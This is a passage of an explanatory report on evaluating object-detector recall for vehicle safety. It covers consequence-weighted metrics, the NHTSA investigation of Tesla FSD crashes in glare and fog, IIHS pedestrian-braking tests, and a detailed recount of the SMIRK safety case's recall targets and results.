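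How a developer should compare recall on children and adults depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether the training data are causing the misses should compare children with adults whose boxes are the same height, which removes the effect of size. The comparison should instead be made at the same distance from the car if the purpose is to find out who is at risk, because a child 20 metres ahead is in equal danger whether the detector missed her because she is small or because children are rare in the training data.

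### Weighting misses by their consequences

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, connect misses to collisions with a simple product:

collision rate = rate of perception errors × chance of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision

Oboril and colleagues apply their analysis separately to misses and false alarms, and to different speeds and kinds of road. They calculate from recordings of German motorway traffic that the error rate must stay below one in 100,000 for a car to go a million hours between collisions.

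Multiplying the rate of dangerous situations by the detector's overall error rate gives the rate of dangerous errors only if errors are equally common in dangerous and safe situations. Suppose 1 percent of situations are dangerous and the detector fails in 1 percent of all situations. If danger and failure are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 situations. But if the detector fails in 10 percent of the dangerous situations, they coincide once in 1,000, even with the same overall error rate. Independence is a risky assumption in towns, where a parked van that hides a child causes both the miss and the danger.

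The alternative is to judge each miss in its own situation. One simple method is to compute recall only for objects with a short time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If a car is driving at 10 m/s, a four-second limit would include a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, who is three seconds away, and exclude one 50 metres ahead, who is five seconds away.

Kaul and colleagues score each missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment during the miss. They count less than 2 m/s² as safe and more than 6 m/s² as an imminent danger. By this measure, between 70 and 84 percent of the cars and trucks missed on nuScenes were safe to miss, depending on the system and the type of vehicle. Of the misses that required more than 3 m/s², 42 percent never had a time to collision below two seconds. The two measures differ partly because time to collision assumes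 constant speeds, while the braking score allows for a car ahead that is slowing down.

These results depend heavily on which objects count as in the way. Kaul and colleagues counted anything the car could possibly hit within five seconds, ignoring lanes and kerbs, so about 90 percent of the missed cars with a critical score on nuScenes were not in the car's path, and half of them were more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter test, based on the predicted paths of both vehicles, cut critical misses from 2,946 to 47. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend the scores for finding cases to examine, not for certifying that a car is safe.

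### Asking the planner

Instead of writing rules for what matters, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, let a planner decide. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, as a probability for each cell of a grid. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their score, PKL, adds up the difference between the two predictions:

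PKL = sum over future times of D(positions given true objects ‖ positions given detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A detector scores zero if it makes no errors or if its errors would not change the plan.

When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene, PKL penalised the loss of close or fast vehicles more. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, barely changed with the vehicles' distance or speed. Philion and colleagues also took 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed and asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses, although comments from some workers suggested they hadn't understood the task. The paper also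 acknowledges that PKL gives little weight to people on the pavement while the car waits at a light, although a driverless taxi needs to detect them.

A planner can also be used to predict where a miss would matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) gives the planner hypothetical objects in different places and runs the detector where an object would change the plan. In simulation on 155 routes, this led to fewer unnecessary hard stops than every other perception set-up tested, and significantly fewer missed braking episodes than two of them. The experiment measured braking behaviour, not safety, and braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on these routes.

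### Boxes that err on the safe side

A box in the wrong place can be as dangerous as a miss. If a detector places a lorry two metres too far away, the car may brake late, while a box two metres too close only makes it drive more cautiously. Ordinary IoU gives both errors the same score. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called USC, which is highest when the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The paper averages USC with NDS to get NDS-USC. In an earlier closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next, NDS-USC had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP.

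A related measure, EC-IoU, gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. Liao and colleagues used it to match boxes in a test of roadside sensors at an intersection near Munich. Adding roadside lidar to the car's own raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 with ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 with EC-IoU. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

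After EC-IoU was added to the training of SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the car's path, the collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, or by 30 percent, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer choosing by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. But the collision rates come from checking planned paths against recorded nuScenes scenes, so other road users couldn't react to the car, and its earlier decisions didn't affect the situations it faced later.

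The estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at an intersection from 5.5 to 2.7 a year is much weaker. It relies on treating an assumed correlation between detection scores and collisions as causal, and the size of the effect comes from random variation in collision counts. For an intersection with one collision a year, the same formula predicts that the sensors would prevent 1.2 collisions a year, which is more than occur.

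### Do detection scores predict driving?

Schreier and colleagues tested this with 16 lidar detectors: eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. They ran each detector with the same planner on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines progress along the route with collisions and traffic violations.

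| Measure | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The planner-based measure in the last row did worse than average precision, even though it used the planner that drove the car.

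With 16 detectors, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.805 runs from about 0.5 to 0.93, so the ranking of these measures is uncertain. The half-trained detectors also make prediction easier, since they are likely to be worse at everything. More importantly for distribution shift, the study compares different detectors, so it doesn't show whether a ten-point fall in one detector's score in fog leads to more collisions. Its measures also don't include recall at the threshold in use.

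Later studies of whole driving policies give mixed results on how well offline scores predict driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that errors on recorded data predicted driving in simulation even less well than earlier work had suggested. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13 percent in CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on two benchmarks. Distance from the recorded human path didn't predict the closed-loop driving score, but a combined score for safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with it. The collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45, because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum on it. Recall in clear weather could be a poor predictor for the same reason if most detectors find nearly everyone close to the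 car.

### Choosing the weights

Critics of consequence-weighted measures object that the results depend on a particular planner or set of assumptions. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes such a measure, accepts that the same detections can score differently with another planner. It advises developers to verify the planner first and compare only scores from the same planner. *PEM* (2023) argues more broadly that no perception measure generalises easily to every driving policy, because what a car needs to detect depends on how it drives. A cautious car can tolerate a late detection that would cause a faster one to crash.

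Plain recall doesn't avoid this problem, because it also uses weights. If object i has weight v_i, and d_i is 1 when the detector finds it and 0 when it doesn't, then

weighted recall = sum of (v_i × d_i) / sum of v_i

Plain recall sets every v_i to 1, so a parked car 50 metres away in another lane counts as much as a stationary one 10 metres ahead. Few people would choose equal weights for a braking system, but everyone knows what they are, and they stay the same when the company updates its planner.

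Developers can often agree on which detector is better without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose a test has eight distant pedestrians and two near ones. Detector A misses one near pedestrian, and detector B misses two distant ones. A has the higher plain recall, at 90 percent to B's 80. If a near pedestrian counts five times as much as a distant one, B has the higher weighted recall, at 89 percent to A's 72. B is better whenever a near pedestrian counts more than twice as much as a distant one, so the developers only have to agree that missing one near pedestrian is worse than missing two distant ones.

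## Evidence from vehicles on roads and test tracks

A crash involves the whole vehicle, including its cameras, detector, tracking software, planner and brakes, and usually a driver who is supposed to be watching. Because the outcome is real, researchers don't have to assume how a planner would respond to a missed object. But people outside the company can rarely see the detector's recall, and when a driver brakes in time for something the detector missed, there may be no public record of it.

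For a car with a supervising driver, a rough model is

crashes = encounters × chance of a long miss × chance that the driver doesn't recover in time

Suppose cars come up behind slow traffic in glare 10,000 times. The detector misses the traffic for too long in 1 percent of these encounters, and drivers avoid a crash in 95 percent of those, which leaves five crashes. If a software update doubled the long misses to 2 percent but earlier warnings let drivers avoid a crash in 97.5 percent of those cases, there would still be five crashes, and the crash count wouldn't show that the detector had become worse.

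### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system for this change, a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened investigation PE24031 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which cars using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

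On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, and the number of vehicles covered from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system in the crashes reviewed failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with either no warning or a late one. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

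Tracking software can bridge a short gap in detections, but it can't help with a vehicle that the detector never found. NHTSA doesn't say how many crashes involved each of these two failures.

Crash investigations also aren't evidence that FSD usually misses vehicles in glare, because investigators see the drives that ended in a crash, and a long miss is one of the main causes of crashes. If FSD missed the vehicle ahead once in 10,000 encounters and crashed each time it did, every crash file would still include a miss.

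NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect since 2024. It first described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and now describes a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Poor recall in fog is therefore not in itself the alleged defect. The narrower definition makes sense for a system that relies on the driver as backup, but it means the case may close without anyone outside Tesla learning how much recall falls.

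### Tesla's updates and the missing crashes

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. The other six would presumably have happened anyway. NHTSA says its concern covers both the original system and the updated one. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after.

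Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. This would improve the detector's input, whereas the update to the monitor concerns when the driver gets a warning. The claim covers only glare. Even if it is right, counting photons more precisely can't reveal a vehicle hidden by thick dust, because the dust blocks or scatters light before it reaches the camera.

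The true count is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Separately, NHTSA (2025) began auditing Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed.

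### Detection distances and warning times

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One comes close to a request for detector recall under distribution shift. Tesla must give the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the severity of each condition, such as the visibility range. If it has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from that in clear air.

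A detection distance is easier to connect to a crash than an average precision score. Rearranging the braking formula from the previous section gives the distance that a car at speed v needs to stop for a stationary vehicle:

distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. The table assumes firm braking at 6 m/s², with a delay of 0.5 seconds if the car brakes by itself and 2.5 seconds if a driver has to notice an alert and take over.

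| Speed | Car brakes by itself | Driver responds to an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 51 m |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 97 m |
| 110 km/h | 93 m | 154 m |

If fog cut the detection distance to 80 metres, the car could still stop by itself from 80 km/h but not from 110. A driver who got no alert until the car detected an obstacle would brake too late even at 80 km/h. The monitor therefore has to react to the fog before the car detects an obstacle. NHTSA accordingly asks how long the system takes to recognise each condition, alert the driver and then disengage, and which conditions it can't recognise.

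A maximum detection distance can make a detector look better than it is, though. A detector that finds a tenth of vehicles at 150 metres could have the same maximum as one that finds nearly all of them at that distance. Recall at each distance, measured at the threshold used in the car, would be much more informative.

For the monitor, the agency asks for more standard figures: thresholds, true and false positives, true and false negatives, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It asks for these for two versions, which Tesla calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. True negatives can be counted here because the monitor classifies visibility as degraded or not, and there are identifiable moments when visibility is good.

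The counts matter because even a good monitor can give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose the cameras are degraded for 100 of every 10,000 minutes, and the monitor warns in 95 percent of the degraded minutes and 1 percent of the clear ones. It then gives 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones. A company has a reason to make such warnings rarer or less intrusive, but either change can leave a driver less time to react when the warning is correct. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants Tesla to provide its reasons for the change, any safety studies, and the trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking.

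On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA also closed a 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That is some evidence that the false braking in those cars did little harm. It doesn't show that Tesla could lower its thresholds freely, because a more sensitive system would presumably brake unnecessarily more often.

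Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly shows radar catching what cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title. NHTSA says only that the document is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and that cameras alone would be safer.

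The answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to September 23, including those on individual crashes, photon counting and false braking. The answers on mileage and detection distances were still due on August 12. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published any of the answers by early December 2026, and there was no sign of a recall or the case closing. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would end by September 2027.

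### Nine crashes in how many miles?

Nine crashes would be a rate of 0.9 per million miles if the cars had driven 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust, but 0.009 if they had driven a billion. Nobody outside Tesla can say which rate is closer to the truth, or whether human drivers would have done better in the same conditions. Even if the mileage were known, the rate would be very uncertain, because a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 4 to 17 crashes over the same distance.

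Federal crash reports can't fill the gap. A 2021 standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. NHTSA cautions that the data are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they travel. Manufacturers have those figures but don't report them. The number of crashes is also uncertain. According to NHTSA, a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, and multiple reports of the same crash can inflate the totals.

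The July letter asks Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, by model and driving mode. The request doesn't cover the period of the fatal crash or separate foggy miles from clear ones. Combining foggy and clear miles could reverse a comparison, as in these invented figures.

| | Crashes per 100 million clear miles | Crashes per 100 million foggy miles | Share of miles in fog | Crashes per 100 million miles overall |
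|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 10 | 100 | 5% | 14.5 |
| Driver-assistance system | 11 | 200 | 1% | 12.9 |

The system is worse in clear air and twice as dangerous in fog, but it looks safer overall because drivers mostly switch it off when fog appears. A changed mix of near and far pedestrians in a test set causes the same problem, although with images a developer can at least count the pedestrians in each group.

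Splitting the mileage by visibility would require a workable definition of reduced visibility. The letter defines it as conditions that the car can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It treats ordinary rain and darkness as conditions that wipers and headlights may deal with. This definition is reasonable for choosing crashes to investigate, but it would exclude a foggy mile in which FSD classified everything correctly. Calculating a crash rate requires a definition that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a measured visibility below 300 metres.

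Crash statistics also depend on which crashes are attributed to the system. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla's safety statistics count a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds, and its July letter uses 15. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control ten seconds before impact, the crash counts under both federal definitions but not under Tesla's.

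The senators also criticise Tesla's comparison with human drivers. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but it compared them with a federal count of crashes after which a vehicle was towed, which includes many milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features. Both choices make FSD look better, so Tesla's figures can't establish that it is safer than a human driver, though this isn't evidence that it is more dangerous.

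More crash reports without mileage won't settle this. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in federal records, but Tesla's redactions make the records hard to interpret. But better data are feasible. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, pooled mileage for individual vehicles from several manufacturers, and its estimates of the benefits of driver assistance agreed with earlier studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports. The senators also want these reports to include operating conditions, which are needed to calculate a separate rate for fog.

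### Track tests of pedestrian braking

On a test track, testers know the exposure exactly because they choose the speed, the lighting and the dummy's path, and count every approach, including those in which the car stops in time.

In tests published in January 2025, IIHS researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road. They varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothing, which included reflective strips of the kind that road workers wear. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in more than four-fifths of the runs, and the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The reflective strips, which make a person easier for human drivers to see, didn't reliably help the Honda and the Mazda and sometimes made their performance worse. A developer who assumed that detectors easily see whatever people easily see would not have thought to collect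 images of pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

These results are for whole cars, so they don't show whether the Honda's detector drew no box around the dummy, gave the box too low a score, or detected the dummy but later software rejected the detection. To find out which happened, a manufacturer would have to record the detector's output during the runs.

A 2022 IIHS study found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but it found no benefit on unlit roads after dark. The study compared similar cars with and without the equipment. This comparison measures the effect of the whole braking system, so it can't be converted into a recall figure for the detector.

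Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, is due to require new cars and light trucks in the US to brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph, in daylight and in darkness, from September 2029. The industry's main trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The official tests take place without rain or fog, so a car could pass all of them and still fail in the conditions that led to the FSD investigation.

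A passed test also covers only a few of the cases possible within its own conditions. Two light levels, four outfits, three speeds, an adult and a child, and three walking directions make 144 combinations, even without varying the weather. A few runs of each combination are weak evidence, because a car that hit the dummy in 45 percent of such approaches would still pass five runs in a row about one time in 20. Manufacturers also know the official scenarios in advance and can tune their cars to them, which makes a pass weaker evidence of how a car will perform on an unfamiliar street.

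A dataset can cover far more people, clothes and streets than a track test, but it can't show whether the car stops. A developer could link the two by recording how far away the dummy is when the detector first finds it on the track, and whether the car then stops in time. If the car needs to detect a pedestrian from at least 30 metres away, the developer can use the dataset to measure recall for real pedestrians at that distance and beyond, in clothing and lighting that the track test left out.

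Road crashes can show which conditions a dataset lacks. The bad-weather dataset ACDC, for example, has no category for sun glare or airborne dust, two of the three conditions in the FSD crashes. The choice of which objects to test also matters. The detector in the opening example found fewer people in fog but the same share of cars, so a developer relying on that result would have had little reason to worry about failing to detect the vehicle ahead.

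## Using recall in a safety case: a pedestrian braking system

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because a recall figure alone can't show that a braking system is safe, the car maker has to work out what could go wrong on the road, derive from that what the detector must do, and show by testing that the detector does it.

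*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. The team also released the code, images and test results, so outsiders can check the argument in detail.

SMIRK assists a driver, who remains in charge of the car. Its radar detects objects in the car's path. If the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK runs a YOLOv5 detector on the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. A runtime monitor then checks whether the object resembles the training images. The car brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and the monitor doesn't reject the detection, and it always brakes at full power.

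Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain very small so that they could finish a whole safety case. It covers single-lane country roads in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic and meets at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

### From a hazard to a target

The argument about missed pedestrians runs as follows.

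| Step | SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car fails to brake for a pedestrian |
| Requirement on the system | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement on the component | Recognise the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds |
| Targets for the detector | Find 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. Miss at most 7 percent within 50 metres. In 99 percent of five-frame sequences, miss the pedestrian no more than once |
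| Evidence | Tests on simulated images kept from the developers, and simulated drives |
| Assumptions | The car stays within its domain, and the requirements above are the right ones |

The 80 metres fit the rest of the design, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds.

Borg and colleagues also considered "ghost braking", where the car brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but judged ghost braking much harder for the driver to control. The detector may therefore produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.

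That reasoning depends on an attentive driver. In a driverless car, nobody would correct a miss, so the 7 percent allowance would need a new justification.

### What the standards ask for

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Developers define the scope, derive requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in development, and test it inside the complete system. Under AMLAS, they must set targets for both performance and robustness, tied to the outputs that matter for safety, and should not rely on a single measure. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same six stages and has developers return to the requirements and the data if verification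 reveals conditions in which the model fails.

ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. A detector that misses a pedestrian while working as designed is a typical case for ISO 21448. The standard requires developers to test the hazardous scenarios they know about, look for ones they don't, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It was still a draft during the SMIRK project, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites the 2022 edition.

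ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it complements the two older standards. It recommends deriving safety requirements partly from a definition of the possible inputs and any shortcomings found in operation. A fall in recall found on the road should therefore feed back into the requirements. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification for automated driving. UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, calls for a safety case covering the whole product and does not set a pass mark for perception.

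These documents list things for developers to argue about, but as Borg and colleagues point out, each company still has to decide how to collect the evidence and why it is enough.

### Where 93 percent comes from

Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent from an example in AMLAS, which requires a component to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues use the example to show how a requirement might be worded and do not derive the figure.

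The SMIRK team say they confirmed the threshold empirically, in a feasibility study and later in system tests. But the detector in the system tests found far more than 93 percent of pedestrians, so those tests can show that this detector is good enough but not that one with 93 percent recall would be.

Other SMIRK requirements are better sourced. Many come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, in which Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require a car to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away. They reason that comfortable braking on a damp road slows a car by about 20 km/h per second, so a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop. At that constant deceleration it would actually stop in 25 metres. That leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h, for the system to react, although the paper doesn't explain the figure that way.

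Gauerhof and colleagues allow one missed frame in five because the next piece of software ignores changes that last a single frame. Their camera records 30 frames a second, while SMIRK's runs at 10. Two missed frames therefore last 0.07 seconds in their car and 0.2 seconds in SMIRK, so a requirement can become looser when developers copy it to another system.

To derive a recall requirement from the hazard, a company could start with the share of dangerous encounters in which it would tolerate a failure to brake. Suppose it accepts one failure in 1,000, and five missed frames in a row make braking too late. In the earlier model of repeated misses, m is the miss rate per frame and q is the chance that another miss follows a miss, so the requirement is

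m × q⁴ ≤ 0.001

| How misses cluster | Highest acceptable miss rate | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between frames | 25% | 75% |
| q = 0.5 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| q = 0.9 | 0.15% | 99.85% |

The same hazard and tolerance can therefore justify a target of 75 percent or 99.85 percent. In this example, 93 percent would be enough only if q were below about 0.35. A company that hasn't measured how misses cluster in its system can't know which row applies. Salay and colleagues call the argument that connects vehicle requirements to component requirements the "missing link" in safety cases, and SMIRK's 93 percent has no such argument behind it.

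The tolerance also has to be based on something, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest the performance of an existing system, a safety standard, or the judgement of people who know the setting. A company might also count on the driver to step in when the system fails. If drivers prevented the collision in nine of every ten failures, the company could accept ten times as many failures, and with q at 0.5 the recall needed would drop from 98.4 to 84 percent. That would be a generous assumption for emergency braking, which is most useful when the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian.

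### Recounting the results

The simulator had eight human figures. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and used another man and woman for internal tests. They reserved a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification, so the training data contained no children or construction workers.

The procedure was otherwise careful. The team fixed the confidence threshold on development data, and engineers from a company that had not built the model ran the verification. The table gives recall at an IoU of 0.5, recomputed from the published counts.

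| Test images | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test, all distances | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Verification, all distances | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Verification, within 80 m | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Verification, within 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Woman, all distances | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Child, all distances | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Construction worker, all distances | 99.9% | 96.2% |

Recall was two points lower in the verification, which showed the detector unfamiliar people, than in the internal test. Within 80 metres, the range that the requirements cover, the detector alone did no worse, with recall of 99.83 percent in the internal test and 99.86 percent in the verification. Of its 4,255 misses in the verification, 4,035 were of the child beyond 80 metres, where it found the child in only 76 percent of images. Within 80 metres it found the child in 99.4 percent, even with the monitor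 running.

The distant misses are most likely due to the pedestrians' small size in the image. At 80 metres, a 1.2-metre child would appear only about 13 pixels tall to SMIRK's camera. Loosely fitting boxes explain at most 507 of these misses, so in most cases the detector drew no box that passed the threshold.

These misses could matter a little. If a child runs towards a car travelling at 70 km/h, the two may close at 85 km/h, and the four-second warning then comes at 94 metres. At 80 metres, 3.4 seconds remain, so a detector that finds the child there should still leave enough time to brake.

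The detector's close misses have a different cause. It missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, the same number as in the "occluded" slice, which in SMIRK means people cut off by the edge of the picture. The domain has no parked vans for pedestrians to step out from behind. The detector apparently missed no one nearby who was fully in view, but this is better evidence about the simulator than about pedestrian detection. On real clear-day images, the detector in the opening example found 55 percent of people.

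Some of the printed results conflict with the counts. With the monitor, the verification table gives a recall of 99.05 percent within 80 metres and 98.05 percent within 50, but the counts give 98.0 and 96.6. To check the 93 percent target, Borg and colleagues use a "TP rate" that divides correct detections by all images, including 5,880 with no pedestrian. A perfect detector would score only 96.3 percent on this measure. The same denominator lowers the miss rate within 50 metres from 3.4 percent to 3.2. Neither mistake changes whether SMIRK meets these two targets on the pooled data.

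### What the monitor cost

Without the monitor, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false positives. The detector produced 330 false positives within 80 metres, or 0.21 percent of images. About half were boxes around pyramids that the team had placed on the road. Most of the others were loose boxes around the child, for which braking would have been right. Nearly all the images contained a pedestrian, so the rate per image understates how easily the detector mistook other objects for pedestrians. It did so in roughly 3 percent of the images without a pedestrian.

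The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds the contents of a box badly, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and rejects the detection. This removed every detection of a pyramid or cube and cut false positives within 80 metres from 330 to 23.

The monitor also discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, or nine for every false positive it removed in the 80-metre range. Of these, 2,546 showed the construction worker, 203 the child and 13 the woman. Borg and colleagues label the worker's images "males", but he was the only man in the verification data, so these results don't show that the monitor works badly for men in general. In the internal test, it discarded only 10 detections of a man in business-casual clothes.

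The worker did look unlike anyone in the training images, so the monitor was correct in that sense, but the detector still recognised him.

The worker's results also show a problem with the 7 percent limit. The simulator ran identical scenarios for each pedestrian, so he should account for about half of the 58,000 images that show either him or the woman within 50 metres. With the monitor on, SMIRK missed him in about 2,590 of his images, or roughly 9 percent. SMIRK passes because the safety case averages his results with those of the woman and the child. Borg and colleagues check the child separately, as the "most troublesome slice", and find that SMIRK meets the targets, but within 50 metres it was the worker whom SMIRK had trouble detecting.

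The limit on repeated misses is also inconsistent. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1 percent of five-frame sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3 percent. More than one miss occurred in 0.13 percent of sequences without the monitor and 2.3 percent with it, so SMIRK with the monitor meets the limit in the table but not the one in the text.

If the misses had been independent, about 0.4 percent of sequences would have had more than one, so the monitor's rejections come in runs. SMIRK's design makes this worse because once the monitor has rejected an object, the system keeps treating it as an anomaly. A single wrong rejection could stop the car from braking for a pedestrian at all.

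### Twenty-five simulated drives

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK began braking in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed versions of the same scenarios with small random changes and never braked for a geometric shape.

A test passed if braking began, so both collisions count as passes. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and SMIRK cut the impact speed to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

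That second result is odd because the two were about a second apart, and even moderate braking for one second would have reduced the speed by 5 m/s. The test report gives the delay before braking as zero, but that delay starts when the radar first predicts a collision within four seconds, so it would still be zero if the radar reacted late. Recall can't reveal such a failure either, because the detector examines an image only after the radar has predicted a collision.

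It was also the only scenario in which the pedestrian came straight towards the car. The team chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations. The scenarios can't cover every pair of conditions, as the team says they do, because six kinds of pedestrian and five directions already make 30 pairs. Anyone relying on these tests would want more runs with a pedestrian coming straight towards the car.

Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 25 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent. The evidence on the construction worker is weaker still, because he appears in only four scenarios and their four altered versions. If the monitor wrongly blocked braking in 9 percent of approaches to him, SMIRK would still pass all eight almost half the time.

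### Fog, night and real roads

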